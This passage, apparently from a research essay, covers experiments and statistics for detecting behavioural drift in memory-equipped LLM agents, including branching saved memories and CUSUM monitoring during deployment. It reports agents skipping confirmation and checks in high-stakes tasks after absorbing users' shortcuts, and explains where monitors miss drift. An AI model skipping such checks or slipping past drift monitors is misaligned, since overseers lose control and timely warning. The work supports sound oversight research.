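| Decisive, no memory | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive, with memory | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful again, memory kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The earlier finding that two thirds of the change remained is for the decisive style score. By the same calculation, 65% of the change in bias towards action and 94% of the change in thoroughness remained. The restored agent's answers also matched its own description poorly, so a developer could have noticed the problem by comparing the two.

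The five messages that built up the memory asked for speed and few caveats, so some of what remained may simply be the agent doing what users asked. Tallam's second pilot avoided this by using 50 neutral technical questions and answers as the memory. It tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, three times each, and measured how far their answers moved from those of the careful agent. When answers were compared by meaning, 78% and 80% of the distance remained for the two models, respectively, after the description was restored. But the control answers were compared only with themselves, so normal variation between two answers from the same agent would count as drift.

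Tallam cautions that the pilot can't show that memory caused the difference, because any extra text in the context might change the answers. The planned larger study would test this with a condition that adds irrelevant text of the same length. Tallam also notes that both models are small and that answer length distorts the second measure, which counts edited characters. GPT-4o mini's answers shrank from 1,580 characters to 318 under the decisive description with memory.

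Neither experiment followed the agent's recovery over time. Tallam measured the restored agent once, with its memory fixed. If the agent had continued working for another 50 updates, its decisiveness might have faded as new memories arrived, which would indicate convergence, or stayed at 5.4, which would indicate a lasting change.

### Branching from old memories

An experimenter can find out what happens at step 5,000 by making many copies of the memory of an agent that has reached that step and running each one for a few more steps. This is the best design for studying shifts that become more likely the longer an agent runs. If none of 100 branches of 20 steps showed a shift, the upper bound on the average hazard over that stretch would be about 0.0015 per step.

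Zhang, Hu and colleagues' agent, whose memory collapsed when its file reached 18,282 tokens, is a good candidate. An experimenter could run 100 single rewrites from that file in fewer steps than two full runs to the collapse would take. If each rewrite at that size has a one in 20 chance of causing a collapse, about five of the 100 would do so. Without a saved file, the experimenter could fill a new one to the same size, but that assumes the chance of collapse depends on the file's size and not on its history of rewrites.

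Copies of one memory tell us about that memory, not about agents in general. The number of independent chains that the branches are worth is roughly

branches / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of branches per memory and r the correlation between branches of the same memory. If r is 0.5, 100 branches from ten memories are worth about 18 independent chains, while 100 branches from 50 memories are worth about 67. An experimenter should therefore collect many old memories and branch each only a few times, unless the question is about one particular agent.

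The collection may also be biased toward stable agents, because developers reset or replace failing agents before they reach step 5,000. A copy of an agent's memory may leave out open tasks, permissions and files stored elsewhere that affect what the agent does.

Branches can also show where a problem lies. Zhu and colleagues asked an agent the same questions under three conditions. The agent searched its own memory in the first, received the relevant memory entries from a perfect search in the second, and received the original passages in the third. If only the perfect search helps, the facts are still in memory but the agent isn't finding them. If only the original passages help, the facts in memory have been lost or garbled.

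An empty memory makes a useful control. *The Memory Trap* (Liang and Fernández Fisac, 2026) compared sessions with and without memory in six leading models. When the memory contained users' requests to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the agents also skipped confirmation and checks in simulated high-stakes tasks, including ones outside coding. A test that repeated only the original chores would not have shown this.

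### Speeding up the process

Manufacturers often test a product under heat or heavy use to estimate how it will age under normal conditions. A laboratory can do something similar by rewriting more of an agent's memory at each step or by passing on less information.

Suppose each rewrite of a memory entry removes 20% of the entry's deviation from the resting point. If an agent rewrites a share s of its entries at each step, the average carry-over coefficient is 1 − 0.2s.

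| Share rewritten per step | Carry-over coefficient | Half-life in steps | Half-life in full replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 34 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 0.998 | 346 | 3.5 |

The three curves look completely different when plotted against steps, but they almost coincide when plotted against full replacements. If that pattern holds, an agent that rewrites 0.1% per step should have a half-life of about 3,500 steps. If real curves at several speeds line up like this, the experimenter has some justification for extending them to an untested speed. If they line up better against the number of writes or the size of the memory, that is evidence about what drives the change.

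The approach depends on the process staying the same when it is sped up. Similarly, in its guide to accelerated tests, the standards organisation ASTM calls it crucial to assume that the mechanism that causes failure under higher stress is also the one that limits a product's life in normal use. For example, heating a plastic part can speed up ageing, but once the part melts, the test no longer measures ageing.

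Rewriting a whole memory at once can cause this sort of qualitative change, because it risks the context collapse described earlier. Zhu and colleagues found another threshold by increasing the number of times a fact changed. An agent that searched its raw history did much worse once the fact had more versions than a search returned. Tests with fewer versions would not have predicted the drop.

Leaving out new information can also accidentally change the process. In the earlier example of an agent that estimates a proportion, passing on fewer old observations speeds up convergence without moving the resting point, but removing the fresh observations moves it. Engineers also run very harsh tests just to find weak points, without estimating a lifetime. Such tests remain useful even when the curves don't line up.

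### Forecasting later steps from earlier ones

An experimenter can also test an extrapolation directly by fitting the candidate models to the early steps, recording each model's prediction for a later step, and only then running the chain that far. Perez and colleagues made a start by comparing predictions from ten steps with texts at step 50, but they judged the match by eye. A recorded forecast should include a range as well as a single value.

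Suppose 20 steps leave two candidates, a random walk and a pull with a carry-over coefficient of 0.98. For chains that start at rest, the forecasts for the variance are:

| Step | Random walk | Carry-over 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20σ² | 14σ² |
| 200 | 200σ² | 25σ² |

Assuming normally distributed errors, a single chain that ends 14σ from its start at step 200 is about 11 times as probable under the random walk as under the pull. Evidence for the pull accumulates more slowly, because a random walk can also end near its start. A chain that ends 5σ away favours the pull by less than two to one, and ten such chains together would favour it by about 400 to one.

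Scoring can't easily separate models whose forecasts nearly agree, such as a random walk and a model with a coefficient of 0.999 at step 200. A model that forecasts well over ten times the original length may also still fail over 500 times that length. A known mechanism can add support for a model's forecasts. In the long-term bacterial experiment, the LTEE, a power law predicted the bacteria's later fitness well. According to the experiment's website, the same power law follows from a model in which beneficial mutations compete and each adds less as fitness rises.

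How the forecast is recorded matters. Tallam wrote down the decision rule for the second pilot two days before running it, but in a private repository, and the program then applied a weaker rule. Both rules led to the same conclusion, but if the result had been less clear, outsiders would have needed a public record to know which rule came first.

### Dividing 10,000 steps

Suppose a laboratory can afford 10,000 steps. It could run 1,000 chains of 10 steps, one chain of 10,000, or something in between. For a weak pull, the choice depends heavily on where the chains start. If the experimenter knows the resting point, the standard error of the estimated pull is

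σ / √(sum of x²)

where x is the distance from the resting point before each step. Distant states therefore contribute far more information than nearby ones. The table shows how many standard errors a pull of 0.001 would be from zero, and the highest hazard at any single step that a clean result would still allow.

| Division | Pull, starting at rest | Pull, starting two standard deviations out | Limit on the hazard at each step reached |
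|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chains of 10 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.3% |
| 100 chains of 100 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 3% |
| 10 chains of 1,000 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 26% |
| 1 chain of 10,000 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 95% |

If the hazard is the same at every step, the rule of three gives the same overall limit of 0.0003 for all four divisions. The divisions differ in what they can detect when the hazard changes with age.

The 1,000 short chains are excellent for detecting shifts that happen early and, if they start far out, a slow linear pull. They cannot detect anything that begins after step 10. In the earlier made-up example of lessons that first help and then harm, they would show a gain of 15 points and no sign of the later loss. They are also vulnerable to measurement noise. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 5σ, the difference between two scores has a noise variance of 50σ². Ten steps of a random walk add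 only 10σ², which a 20% error in the estimate of that variance could hide.

With 100 chains of 100 steps, most of that gain is gone by the end of each chain, and a random walk adds a variance of 100σ², twice the noise. This is probably the best single way to divide the steps if the agent's changes take tens of steps. But if the first compaction comes at around step 100, the chains end just as the risk from compaction begins.

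Ten chains of 1,000 steps would reach the eventual loss of 10 points and cover more than one half-life of the slow pull, but ten chains are too few to measure how much agents differ. A shift that affects one agent in ten would be absent from all ten chains 35% of the time.

Only the single long chain would reach a failure such as the memory that outgrew its model's input limit after more than 2,000 tasks, but it could not show whether other agents fail in the same way. If the chain shifted once, and the chance of a shift were the same at every step, that chance could be anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. At one minute per step, the chain would also take a week, while 1,000 parallel chains would finish in ten minutes.

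A mixture of the four designs is usually better than any one alone. The laboratory could use 4,000 steps to run two chains of 2,000, saving each agent's memory every 500 steps. It could use another 4,000 to run 25 branches of 20 steps from each of the eight saved memories, and the last 2,000 to run 100 chains of 20 steps that start far from the suspected resting point. The long chains would show which changes come late, and the branches would show whether those changes recur from the same memory. The displaced chains would test for a slow pull toward the resting point. Two long chains would still be a small sample of agents, and no run would go past step 2,020.

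### Monitoring during deployment

A deployed agent eventually runs for more steps than any laboratory chain, so its developer has to keep testing it. The simplest way is to ask the same questions at regular intervals and compare the answers with a baseline. The agent should answer from a copy of its state that the developer then discards, or the tests will become part of its memory.

Tests should include tasks that require the agent to use facts, as well as direct questions about them. When Zhu and colleagues replaced direct questions with tasks that depended on the same facts, such as writing an email to the user's gym, accuracy was lower across the memory systems and scenarios they tested. Tests should also include requests that the agent's rules forbid, to reveal any rules lost in compaction.

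Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for treating the results as a continuous series and raising an alarm when a running statistic crosses a threshold. The statistic could track the refusal rate, the error rate or the number of user corrections. An alarm might lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard method of this kind. As Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains, it adds up small deviations that would not be alarming individually:

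Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + Xₙ − μ₀ − k)

Here Xₙ is the latest score, μ₀ its normal average and k an allowance for ordinary variation. The best value of k is half the shift the developer most wants to detect. The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose a developer runs 20 tests a day on an agent that normally breaks a rule in 5% of them, and wants to detect a rise to 20%. For yes-or-no results, Bourazas's formula gives an allowance of about 2.2 violations a day, which is subtracted from each day's count before it is added to a running total. Normally there is one violation a day on average, so the total tends to fall back to zero. After the shift there are four on average, so the total rises by about 1.8 a day. With a threshold of 5, the alarm would take three or four days.

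False alarms would be rare. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model can stop reasoning, states the standard guarantee that, if the total is measured in units of log-likelihood, a threshold of ln γ gives an average of at least γ checks before a false alarm. The threshold of 5 violations is about 7.8 in those units, which means an average of at least 2,400 days before a false alarm. But a rise in the violation rate to 8% would probably go unnoticed for a long time, because the total tends to grow only when the rate is above about 11%.

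Smaller shifts take longer to detect. This table uses Bourazas's thresholds and approximation for a one-sided test, with the allowance set to half of each shift.

| Average checks between false alarms | Average delay for a shift of one standard deviation | Average delay for a shift of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 checks | 15 checks |
| 200 | 7 checks | 19 checks |
| 1,000 | 10 checks | 31 checks |

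Making false alarms ten times rarer roughly doubles the detection delay for the smaller shift and less than doubles it for the larger one. A company with 1,000 agents may need to accept that delay, because if it checks each agent daily and allows one false alarm per 200 checks, it will get about five false alarms a day.

These figures assume that successive scores are independent, which is often false for an agent that carries its state forward. In Bourazas's example, a carry-over coefficient of 0.5 cuts the average time to a false alarm from 200 checks to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each score from the previous one and monitor the prediction errors. But if the developer predicts scores with a random-walk model, random-walk drift produces normal-looking errors however far the agent drifts, so the test doesn't flag it.

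The choice of baseline raises a similar problem. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found in simulations that a fixed baseline raised alarms when agents were legitimately learning, while a baseline that moved with recent behaviour could miss slow change. A developer could use a fixed baseline for rules that should never change and a moving one for skills that should improve.

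#### What happened when monitors were tested

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested several monitors on conversations of 100 turns. Three models had to track changing quantities, such as warehouse stock. With the full conversation in context, their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within 20 turns, before a monitor could establish a normal baseline. In GPT-4o mini, repeated answers became more similar as accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only for inconsistency would have been reassured.

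Şenol then gave the models a correct summary of the quantities at every turn, which prevented the early collapse, and made the questions harder partway through. A CUSUM monitor with rules fixed in advance detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with another. Part of the problem was a design that could not raise an alarm before turn 40. But single conversations also contain little information. Şenol shows that the smallest drop in accuracy a simple threshold test can reliably detect is

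(z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) / √(mW)

where m is the number of conversations and W the number of recent turns that the test averages. σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer's score before and after the drop, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted rates of false alarms and missed drops. With 20 turns, a starting accuracy of 80%, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest drop is 24 percentage points for one conversation and 5 for 18. Those figures are for a single look at the data. In simulations of the monitors themselves, one conversation was enough only for drops of about 50 points, while 18 were enough for drops of 10.

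Pooling works for changes that affect many agents at once, such as a new model, but it can hide a rare shift in a single agent. If one agent in 18 loses 50 points, the average falls by less than 3. A developer worried about both needs a pooled test for small, common changes and a separate high-threshold test for each agent.

The false-alarm rate needs testing as well. Şenol points out that two clean records without an alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%, and twelve with a rate as high as 22%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 clean records without an alarm. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) proposes measures that need no test questions, including how much each message helps to predict the reply. The paper does not yet set an alarm threshold or measure false alarms or detection delays, so nobody knows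 how well these measures would work as a monitor.

After an alarm, the developer can estimate when the shift began from the last time the CUSUM total was at zero, restore the memory saved just before then, and rerun the same stretch 50 times. If nearly every rerun shifts, something in the memory or the tasks probably makes the shift likely. If only one does, the original shift may have been a rare accident, and a reset may be enough.
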